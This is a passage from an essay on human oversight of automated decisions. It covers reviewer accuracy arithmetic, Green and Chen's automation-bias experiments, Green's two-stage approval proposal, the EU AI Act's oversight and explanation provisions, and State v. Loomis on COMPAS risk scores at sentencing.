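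The same arithmetic applies to the false positives in Green and Chen's experiment. Even if participants corrected none of the score's false positives, they must have added new ones for at least 5.2% of the harmless defendants whom the score had rated correctly. If they corrected 40% of the score's false positives, they must have added new ones for 9.7% of that group.

Selective adherence means that *c*, the share of errors the reviewer corrects, can differ between groups. Suppose a program decides equal numbers of cases from a majority and a minority group and errs in 20% of each, and the reviewer wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions in both. If she corrects 60% of the errors about the majority but only 20% of those about the minority, the majority's error rate falls to 12% and the minority's stays at 20%. The average is 16%, the same as if she had corrected 40% of the errors in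 both groups.

So far every error has counted equally. If each error a reviewer corrects would have done harm L, and each error she introduces does harm K, review reduces total harm when ecL > (1 − e)sK. Suppose the reviewer in the first example checks 1,000 loan refusals, 50 of them wrong. She reverses 20 of the wrongful refusals, but also grants about 48 loans that the bank was right to refuse. This increases the number of errors, but it still reduces total harm if a wrongful refusal does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a bad loan. When judges override recommendations to release people, the weighting counts against review, because the errors they introduce put people in jail.

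Reviewing only some decisions can also help. Suppose a program handles 1,000 loan applications. It refuses 300, 60 of them wrongly, and approves 700, 35 of them wrongly. Its overall error rate is 9.5%, below this reviewer's break-even point, so if she checks every decision, errors rise from 95 to about 102. If she checks only the refusals, errors fall to 83. She then misses all the wrongful approvals, and every change she makes favours the applicant. Whether the bank should see this bias as a fault depends on how bad it thinks a wrongful refusal is.

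An appeals desk narrows the pool further, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. A reviewer who would do harm by checking every refusal may therefore do good by checking only appeals. Green's objection that many people never appeal is serious and gives an agency reason to make appeals easier, but it does not show that the reviewers would do badly.

### Training, interfaces and workload

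If review fails because *c* is too low or *s* too high, an agency could try to improve its reviewers. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, but he does not expect training to solve the problem. Studies have found that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Agencies also give the job to people who are poorly placed to do it. They adopt a program because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to notice when its predictions are wrong.

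Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reported a second experiment, which compared several ways of presenting a score. In it, 1,156 people predicted the behaviour of defendants before trial and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Green and Chen measured improvement on a scale where 0 is the performance of unaided people and 1 is that of the score alone. People who simply saw the score reached 0.46 for defendants and 0.68 for loans. Those who had to make their own estimate first, and could revise it after seeing the score, reached 0.60 and 0.82, which was the best result in the experiment but still worse than the score alone. Psychologists call this requirement a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they see the answer.

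Telling participants the true outcome after every case, which resembles a form of training, reduced improvement to 0.01 for defendants and 0.33 for loans. After seeing one yes-or-no outcome, many participants stopped following the score and moved towards answers of 0% or 100%, although a good estimate is usually somewhere in between. In the pretrial task, 43% matched the score on the first case, compared with an average of 26% afterwards. Real loan officers would learn more slowly whether borrowers default, but they could draw the same wrong lesson from a few memorable cases.

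Explanations have a mixed record too. In Green and Chen's experiment, telling people which features had moved the score did not make them significantly more accurate than showing the score alone. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises later work in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem unaided. A loan officer can check a note saying that the program refused a loan over two missed payments in March, but not a list of statistical weights.

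These experiments used simple scores, and language models now do some of the reviewing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments that language models made while checking compliance tasks. Elaborate accounts of the steps behind the work made some of the models confidently reject correct work, which worsened *s*, but did not make the models miss more errors. An agency that tested only how many errors its reviewers caught would not have noticed the problem. Human reviewers may react differently, but an agency should measure both shares whoever does the reviewing.

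Workload is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. An officer with a long queue who can accept a score with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it has a strong incentive to accept. Yet some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. Such a rule may lower *s* by stopping careless overrides, but it will probably discourage some good ones too.

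Even a well-trained reviewer may be right to defer to a program that is usually correct if the reviewer has no new information about the case. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people checking an AI that they knew to be mostly but not always correct, and concludes that giving them useful help is far from simple.

### Cover for the system and blame for the reviewer

Green's second finding would matter even if reviewers became very good. He argues that the promise of human oversight makes people less critical of the program, so agencies can adopt tools they should have rejected. The Austrian employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support to give job seekers. The service praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when people criticised it, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

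The individual reviewer can take the blame for a system's errors. Detroit police wrongly arrested a black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation. The chief said that facial recognition had not failed and that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks that the chief and the companies bear more of the responsibility, since they chose to give the officers the system.

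At that error rate, almost any real check would have helped. A department might defend the system as a source of tips, most of them bad, that detectives must investigate before arresting anyone. Green would still object, because he thinks police facial recognition violates civil liberties however well detectives check the results. His complaint about Detroit therefore combines an argument about accuracy with one about civil liberties, and a reader can accept the first without the second.

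The evidence for his second finding is weaker than for the first. Examples such as Austria and Detroit show officials using the reviewer as a defence, but they do not show that anyone would have rejected the system without a reviewer. The 7-point rise in uptake that Sele and Chugunova measured gives the claim some experimental support, although their participants were choosing help for themselves rather than a system to use on others. The claim that misplaced blame causes harm is easier to accept, because even a competent reviewer has no say over which program her agency buys, how many cases she must handle or which rules she must follow.

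### Green's two stages

Green wants agencies to justify a high-stakes program before they use it, rather than let programs run unchecked or give up algorithms altogether.

In the first stage, an agency writes a report explaining why the program suits the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the program was, and Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For other uses, the agency has to consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the program is. To count as trustworthy, a program must have been shown by tests to be accurate and fair, and outsiders must be able to inspect it. Higher-stakes decisions require stronger proof.

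| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy program** | Mainly or only people, unless rigorous research shows that the program helps | Only people |
| **More trustworthy program** | Mainly or only the program | Mainly or only people, unless rigorous research shows that the program helps |

Judging a claimant's intent, as MiDAS did, would belong in the right-hand column. Green accepts that too much human involvement could lower the quality of a decision that needs little discretion and is made by a trustworthy program. The duty to review each case can therefore shrink as programs improve, but only for decisions that need little discretion.

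If people will work with the program, Green would also require the agency to show that the program improves their decisions and that they can perform the oversight expected of them. Developers would test this first on laypeople, who are cheap and quick to recruit, and then on the professionals who will use the program. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring those professionals, for instance by checking whether overrides differ by race. Green would presume that human oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does.

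In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the program without approval. For local governments, Green's model is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. It requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's consent. For state and federal agencies, he suggests notice-and-comment, the procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must respond to them.

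Institutional review could catch a faulty rule like Michigan's wage averaging, which staff applied because it was agency policy. But a city council cannot find the document missing from one person's file, and that person cannot require the council to look for it. Institutional review is therefore a poor replacement for an appeal, though it is a good replacement for a reviewer whose job was to vouch for the whole system.

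His burden of proof could also rule out scores that reduce mistakes. In Green and Chen's first experiment, the score made people more accurate, but they were bad at judging when to trust it. A score like that would pass the first half of Green's test and fail the second, so a court might have to go back to unaided judges who make more mistakes. The racial differences in how participants used the score are a reason for caution and might justify going back. On harm reduction alone, though, an agency should compare reviewers using the score with its current process, and a modest improvement could be worth having even if the reviewers are mediocre.

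The second stage depends on who takes part, and Green admits that properly involving the public is an unsolved problem. Council members may defer to an agency's report on its own program, much as a caseworker defers to a score. A majority may also approve a system that its members will never be subject to, so Amsterdam's attempt to involve welfare recipients is a useful comparison.

### Does the evidence count against a hearing?

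Someone who wants a hearing for its own sake may care little about *c* and *s*, so evidence that reviewers correct few errors does not refute her position.

Green's evidence also has little bearing on whether hearings improve accuracy. Participants in his experiments with Chen read a short profile and typed a number, without speaking to a defendant or a borrower. In a hearing, the decision subject can supply the new information that those participants lacked, so a hearing officer might well have a higher *c*.

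Some of the evidence does matter for hearings. A hearing officer who follows the program whatever people tell her is not giving them a real hearing, because in practice she could not decide otherwise. A very low reversal rate might be a sign of this, or it might mean that the program was right and the appeals were weak. To tell the two apart, an agency could give officers test cases in which the person clearly rebuts the program's finding, and see whether they change the result. This would measure whether officers listen, which is closer to the purpose of a hearing than the overall error rate is.

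The share of correct automated decisions that an officer overturns also matters. If the budget is fixed and she grants benefits to the wrong applicants, someone with a better claim goes without.

Green's position is compatible with valuing hearings for their own sake. He holds that some decisions need human judgment because they depend on an individual's circumstances, and he would reject some programs however accurate they were. The first stage of his proposal mainly tests whether a reviewer improves outcomes, and the usual measures he mentions are accuracy and fairness. An agency could answer that its reviewer is there to hear people out. It would then need different evidence, showing that people can reach the reviewer and that she has time to listen, responds to what they say, and can change the decision when they are right.

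## The EU AI Act and human oversight as a product safety duty

Green would make each agency explain what its reviewer is for. The EU's legislators set that purpose themselves for every system that the AI Act classes as high-risk, including systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public administration. Under Article 14, human oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". This aim is very close to the harm-reduction justification, and the Act regulates software much as older EU laws regulate toys and lifts.

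### What the overseer must be able to do

The Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys its scoring program from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the firm to design the program so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The firm may build oversight measures into the program, specify measures for the bank to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the program's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

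The firm must also supply the program in a form that enables the bank's overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the program can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the program in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the program to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

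An overseer must therefore be able to reverse a loan refusal, but Article 14 does not require her to read every refusal or to reconsider one when the applicant asks. A bank could probably comply by sending out refusals automatically while a trained employee monitors the results and can step in. Article 22 of the GDPR may require more in an individual case.

Koulu describes four forms of human oversight in the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. In the first two, a person checks individual decisions. They can be required to approve every rejected social security application before the rejection takes effect, or to review a rejected credit card application afterwards. In the third, a person monitors the system and can stop it. The fourth puts limits in the design, such as a driverless car that hands over control in certain situations. Article 14 leaves room for all four, but its general requirements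 for high-risk systems are closest to the third.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the bank. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the bank must follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The version adopted in 2024 also requires deployers to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may be dangerous, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the regulator. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

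Articles 14 and 26 together cover most of what meaningful human involvement requires: information, competence and authority. Neither mentions time, though "necessary support" might include it. An overseer with hundreds of files to review on a short deadline would want a more explicit guarantee.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 requires a check on each result only for remote biometric identification systems. These systems compare someone's face or other biometric data with a database, typically at a distance and without the person's active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

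If each checker wrongly confirms 30 of every 100 false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9. The second check will also reject some true matches. If each checker recognises 90% of true matches, both will recognise only 81%.

The benefit depends on the two people checking independently. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, distinguishes sequential from parallel checks in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight. In a sequential check, the second person reviews the first one's decision, while in a parallel check neither knows the other's answer. A second checker who knows that a colleague has already said yes may simply agree, so the 9 wrong confirmations could rise back towards 30. The word "separately" in Article 14 points to parallel checks, though the same blurred photograph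 may still fool both people.

The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest, as it did in Detroit. Article 26 keeps a weaker protection for police systems that identify people after a delay rather than in real time. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on such a system's output, but one officer's confirmation might be enough to meet this requirement.

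### Who is owed the oversight

Article 14 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, which also cover matters such as risk management and record-keeping. The provider uses a CE marking, the same mark that appears on toys, to show that a system meets these requirements. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, enforce them. A system must therefore allow for human oversight before anyone uses it to make a decision, and the provider owes this duty to the public through regulators.

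The bank must therefore appoint overseers even if no applicant ever complains. Such a duty would have been valuable in Michigan, where many people learned of the accusation against them too late to appeal. An applicant also cannot waive the duty. She may prefer an instant automated answer, but nothing in Article 14 makes the duty depend on her wishes, and the overseers are there to protect other applicants too. The article allows only one exemption, from the second biometric check, and only legislators can grant it.

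She cannot invoke the duty on her own behalf either. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* notes that anyone with grounds to think the Act has been infringed can complain to a market surveillance authority. This could expose a bank with no trained overseers. But a complaint about the system is an indirect way to get one decision changed, because the refusal could be a mistake even if the bank followed every rule, and breaking several would not make it one.

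The Act gives even less support to the consent justification. Article 26, as adopted, requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing one. The Act does not require deployers or employers to ask for these people's consent.

Article 14 can reasonably be read as aiming at more than preventing wrong decisions. Fundamental rights include human dignity, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* notes, so refusing to hear a person might itself be a harm that oversight should prevent. On this reading, Article 14 would leave more room for hearings than it first appears to. But the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects this idea with a principle from safety regulation,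 that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. On that approach, a provider may leave some risk in place when removing it would be unreasonable, whereas Duff and Waldron think a defendant is owed a hearing however small the risk of a mistake.

The oversight duty can shrink as a program improves, because the measures have to match the risk, but it does not disappear. Credit scoring is high-risk because of what banks use it for, so people must be able to oversee even an extremely accurate program effectively.

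### An explanation on request

The Act does give the person affected by a decision one right of her own. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

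The right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply. EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 is overshadowed by the equivalent right in the GDPR.

The larger problem for the loan applicant is how little she can do with the explanation. Suppose the bank tells her that the program gave heavy weight to two missed payments, and she has a letter showing that the lender recorded them by mistake. Article 86 gives her no right to present the letter to anyone, or to demand that a person reconsider the refusal, that the bank reverse it, or that the bank decide without the program next time. It doesn't even require a person to write the explanation. In Crootof and colleagues' terms, the right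 to an explanation serves only the justificatory role.

An explanation can still help someone prepare a challenge under another law. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) describes an explanation as often a prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That standard would rule out a vague paragraph about "various factors", but the applicant would still have to find her right to challenge the decision outside Article 86.

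### Better decisions as the test of oversight

The EDPS paper, published in September 2025, disclaims any legal interpretation, but its definitions show what follows if oversight is meant to reduce risk. It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" when that involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

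The EDPS test is stricter than meaningful human involvement in one way and more lenient in another. A reviewer with enough time, information and authority might listen carefully to 200 applicants and find that the program was right about all of them. Her involvement would be meaningful in the earlier sense, because she could have decided otherwise, but she would have improved no decisions. A colleague who corrected 20 errors without hearing from any applicant would pass the EDPS test.

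Following an interdisciplinary study by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS sets four conditions for effective oversight:

- the system gives the overseer a means to intervene and override it
- she has the information she needs to understand and evaluate its decisions
- she has agency, so that she can actually override a decision when appropriate
- she has "fitting intentions", meaning that she tries to make the decisions fair and to respect people's rights

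Most of the paper is about why organisations wrongly take such conditions for granted. It rejects twelve assumptions about systems, overseers and how they work together. These are some of them, with the cases it uses as evidence:

| Assumption | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A decision is not automated if a person makes it | Durham police's reoffending scores, from 2017 | Officers frequently followed the score |
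| Overseers have authority | Ofqual's exam grades, 2020 | The external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used its algorithm |
| Overseers have a workable way to override | Poland's profiling of job seekers, 2014–2019 | Advisers were overworked, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | An experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants | Simple explanations of wrong advice led to less accurate choices |
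| Oversight makes up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology | Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge unsafe advice |
| Overseers want to protect the people affected | Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2016–2019 | Targets put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy |

The remaining assumptions are that systems operate within the conditions their designers expected, that they hand unusual cases to people, that automation does not affect human judgment, that people and machines perform better together than either does alone, and that overseers know what to do and can do it.

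Articles 14 and 26 address the first three of the four conditions fairly directly, but they don't mention the overseer's intentions. Robodebt suggests that this omission is serious, as does a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre that the EDPS describes. In experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, participants were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An overseer employed by the bank may be competent, well trained and free to override the program, but still share the bank's view of which customers it wants.

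The EDPS wants organisations to hear from people subject to automated decisions. It recommends surveys, anonymous reports and clear appeal mechanisms, mainly as sources of information about blind spots and patterns of bias that developers and auditors miss. It also says people should receive explanations good enough to let them challenge a decision, and it endorses a proposal by Johann Laux that includes access to the courts. But an organisation could meet the EDPS's definition of meaningful oversight without these protections.

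The paper covers both AI and programs that follow fixed rules. The Act counts a system as AI only if it "infers" how to produce its output, so a rule-based program like MiDAS might fall outside Article 14.

### Oversight that is easy to prove

Before the Act existed, Koulu explained why human oversight appeals to lawmakers. It resembles the way institutions already make decisions, so it requires little legal change, and it is easy to verify, because digital records can show that someone pressed a button or ticked a box. Oversight verified this way can become the "empty procedural shell" that Koulu warns of. The logs that the Act requires could show that an overseer opened a file for four seconds before approving it, but not whether she thought about it.

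How much this matters under Article 14 will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations. A checklist can confirm that a program has a stop button and that staff attended a course. An empirical test could include planted errors, much as airport scanners sometimes display a fictional weapon to test whether staff notice it. Regulators could then estimate the share of errors that overseers correct. If the test also included correct decisions, regulators could estimate the share that overseers wrongly change.

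Planted errors would answer only part of Koulu's criticism. Koulu also argues that legal procedures rely on an encounter with a decision-maker, in which people can speak their minds and receive reasons showing that someone considered what they said. An overseer could detect every planted error without taking part in such an encounter. Koulu accepts that this encounter is not always important, since courts and agencies already settle many routine cases without one. It matters most in exceptional circumstances. These are also the cases in which a person is most likely to have information that the program lacks, so the same conversation would often be needed for both a better outcome and a fair hearing.

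Koulu also complained that EU policy focused on assessing systems in advance and neglected what happens to people afterwards. The contrast between Articles 14 and 86 largely supports this.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), three legal researchers at KU Leuven, read the Act more sympathetically. In *Better together?*, they consider whether it can secure fairness in three senses: non-discrimination, accountability and empathy. They conclude that it does so only partially, and identify four weaknesses.

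First, the provider chooses the oversight measures but may know little about where the deployer will use the system. A firm that sells the same scoring program to banks in Lisbon and Helsinki may not foresee which groups the program will disadvantage in each city. Second, the measures are mainly technical, such as interfaces, and the Act barely addresses how the deployer should organise the work, which leaves a heavy burden on the individual overseer. Third, the Act treats transparency as an aid to oversight and does not account for evidence that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Fourth, it does not guarantee overseers enough time.

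Most of these weaknesses can be fixed. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that providers and deployers cooperate before a system is first used, and that deployers test the oversight tasks and set rules for when people intervene and for how long. These steps could well reduce discrimination and make it clearer who is responsible for a mistake.

Empathy is harder to secure this way. They describe a teacher who talks to a struggling student and can respond because the student tells her about an undiagnosed illness or younger siblings to look after. A bank's overseer who spends another ten minutes with an applicant's file will not learn why the applicant missed two payments. She would have to speak to the applicant, which Article 14 does not require.

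### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its first amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was signed on 8 July and came into force on 27 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated these changes from a larger package so that the new deadlines would take effect in time. Proposed changes to the GDPR remained under negotiation.

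Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates must comply from 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether the delay also covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

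Detailed guidance has been slow. In June 2025, Corrêa and colleagues were still expecting Commission guidelines and harmonised standards, the technical specifications that offer providers a recognised way to comply. The International Organization for Standardization was working on separate guidelines for human oversight. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, it described further guidance as "under preparation". Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own advice on Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*.

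The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but they may limit where it applies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new Article 2(13) for high-risk systems built into certain regulated products. The article allows limits on several of the Act's requirements, including human oversight, where product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify them.

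The bank's scoring program is a stand-alone system, so Article 2(13) will not affect it. But the provision allows an equally protective rule, such as one about sensors or testing, to replace human oversight, which makes sense only if oversight is a means to safety. If people were owed a hearing, a better sensor could not replace it.

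## State v. Loomis and whether a defendant is owed a human judge

Eric Loomis appeared with a lawyer in a Wisconsin court, before a human judge who was free to decide either way. Article 14 of the AI Act does not promise such a hearing. The judge also had a computer-generated risk score, and Loomis argued that using it violated his right to due process. His case also raises the harder question of whether the state would still owe a defendant a human judge if a program could sentence people as well as a judge does.

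### The score and the sentence

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley sets out the facts in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the majority opinion of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but Wisconsin's "read-in" procedure still let the judge consider them at sentencing.

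The court ordered a background report, which included a risk assessment from COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS used Loomis's criminal file and an interview with him to rate his risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten. He scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor still cited them. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision, and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

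Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about prison, and that the court did not know whether the tool compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne answered that he had used the score to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

### Loomis's three complaints

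Loomis claimed that due process entitled him to:

- a sentence based on accurate information, which he could not verify because Northpointe kept its formula secret
- an individualised sentence, rather than one based on how a group of similar people behaved
- a sentence that did not depend on his gender

The state supreme court rejected all three claims. On accuracy, it pointed out that Loomis could check what went into the program. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including that he had 12 previous arrests. He could have challenged any wrong answers, but he could not see how much weight each answer carried.

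The evidence of COMPAS's accuracy was mixed. Researchers in California could not recommend it for use on individuals in 2007, but a 2010 study there found that its general reoffending scale met the conventional standard of 0.70. At that value, a randomly chosen person who reoffended would have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The violence scale fell short of the standard. An analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, concluded that the program wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants, a conclusion Northpointe disputed. Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of its own population.

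On individualised sentencing, Bradley accepted that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals. The state's corrections department gave the example of a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. The department expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. Bradley reasoned that a score used as only one factor among several would add to what the judge knew about the defendant.

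The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender, because the formula was secret. The court reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. It also found that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his gender. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, which might have been more promising because the US Supreme Court had held in Craig v. Boren (1976) that a statistically accurate generalisation about men and women did not justify an Oklahoma law setting different ages for buying beer.

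### When is a score "determinative"?

The court allowed judges to use COMPAS to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may it be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether supervision would be safe. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and the background report must carry these written warnings:

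- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its makers intended it for corrections officials, not for sentencing.

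The court expected the list of warnings to change as research progressed, so a good Wisconsin study could remove one of them. But better predictions would not justify letting the score set the length of a sentence. Sentencing also serves purposes such as retribution, and the likelihood of a future crime does not show how much punishment someone deserves for a past one.

The word "determinative" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the judge would have decided differently without the score. A score that is never determinative in this sense never changes a decision, so there would be little reason to buy it. It could also mean that the other factors would not be enough to justify the sentence. Suppose a defendant's record could justify either probation or prison, and a high score persuades the judge that supervision would be unsafe. The judge appears to comply because the other factors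 support prison, but the defendant is in prison because of the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that has the same problem.

The other factors may not be independent of the score either. COMPAS draws largely on criminal history, which Horne also cited separately. If a judge has read a list of 12 arrests, a score based partly on the same list adds very little evidence. Participants in Green and Chen's first experiment double-counted prior arrests in a similar way.

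Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She admitted that her court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and received few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," yet it had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief.

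Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. Coverage listed on SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* page shows that the justices first asked for the federal government's views. They declined the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* article, so the Wisconsin ruling stood.

### An experiment with the warnings

The Wisconsin court expected its warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested this on 878 American lay people with jury experience. The researchers used 50 past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the likelihood of reoffending, and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying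 the defendants who reoffended within two years. The results were essentially the same when the warnings used plainer language or added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

Judges have more training than jurors, and sentencing is different from bail, so the warnings might work better in a real court. But even a trained judge can't use a general warning to identify which scores are wrong. If she lowers every estimate of 70% to 60%, she changes the correct scores as much as the mistaken ones. The warning about minority offenders is more specific, but a judge who discounted the scores of black defendants alone would be taking race into account, which due process forbids.

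### Could the judge and the defendant change places?

The EU AI Act's preamble states that final decisions in court must remain a human activity. The risks it cites are mainly bias, error and opacity, all of which better software might reduce. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, offer an argument that would survive such improvements. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that people who judge others should themselves be open to the same kind of judgment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

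1. Human judges may produce better outcomes than machines now, but this advantage could disappear as machines improve.
2. In a democracy, citizens judge one another as equals, so whoever judges must be someone who could have stood in the defendant's place.
3. A machine cannot stand in the defendant's place.
4. A human should therefore decide, even if a machine would be just as accurate.

Software could plausibly overtake judges on any task with a measurable result, such as predicting who will reoffend. *An AI Justice at the Wisconsin Supreme Court* (SCOWstats, 2025) describes the attraction of an artificial judge that is fast, tireless and consistent. SCOWstats used Google's NotebookLM to assess how persuasive the parties' briefs were in the court's cases, including those from the term in which the court decided *Loomis*.

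Much of sentencing has no such result to measure, though. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Whether the model or the judges did better depends on whether sympathy is a source of error or a proper part of judging. Outcome-based arguments for human judges may therefore last longer than Brennan-Marquez and Henderson allow, because people cannot agree that a machine sentences better than judges do until they agree on what a good sentence is.

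**Equality between judge and judged.** Frank Pasquale reviewed the article in 2019 for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, and identified two reasons behind this premise. One is that people who could be punished themselves will take the decision more seriously. The other is that citizens are collectively responsible for judgment. The judge should be able to say that she is applying limits "we have decided to impose on ourselves", and the defendant should be able to say that any citizen could have been in the judge's seat.

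An obvious objection is that judges seldom face the risks that defendants face. A well-paid judge in her sixties is very unlikely to be charged with fleeing the police in someone else's car. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that the same law would apply to her if she were, and that no citizen is above it. This is a good reply if the point is equal status, but it does little to support the claim about seriousness, since such a remote risk is unlikely to make her feel what prison is like.

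Even formal reversibility excludes some human judges. An American immigration judge who is a citizen can order deportations but cannot lawfully be deported herself. If her decisions are still legitimate, a judge need not be able to face the same penalty she imposes. It may be enough that she lives under the same legal system and could face some court herself. That requirement is weaker than being able to change places, but it would still distinguish her from a machine.

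The argument fits juries better than judges. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value the jury because jurors respond to the act of judgment as humans rather than as officials. But American juries usually decide guilt and leave the sentence to a judge, and Loomis had no jury because he pleaded guilty.

It seems clear that a program has no liberty, job or family to lose to a prison sentence, but the people who design it and authorise its use can go to prison. If a legislature enacted a sentencing formula, its members would be subject to it like everyone else. Legislatures already set mandatory minimum sentences, which leave a judge little choice once someone has been convicted.

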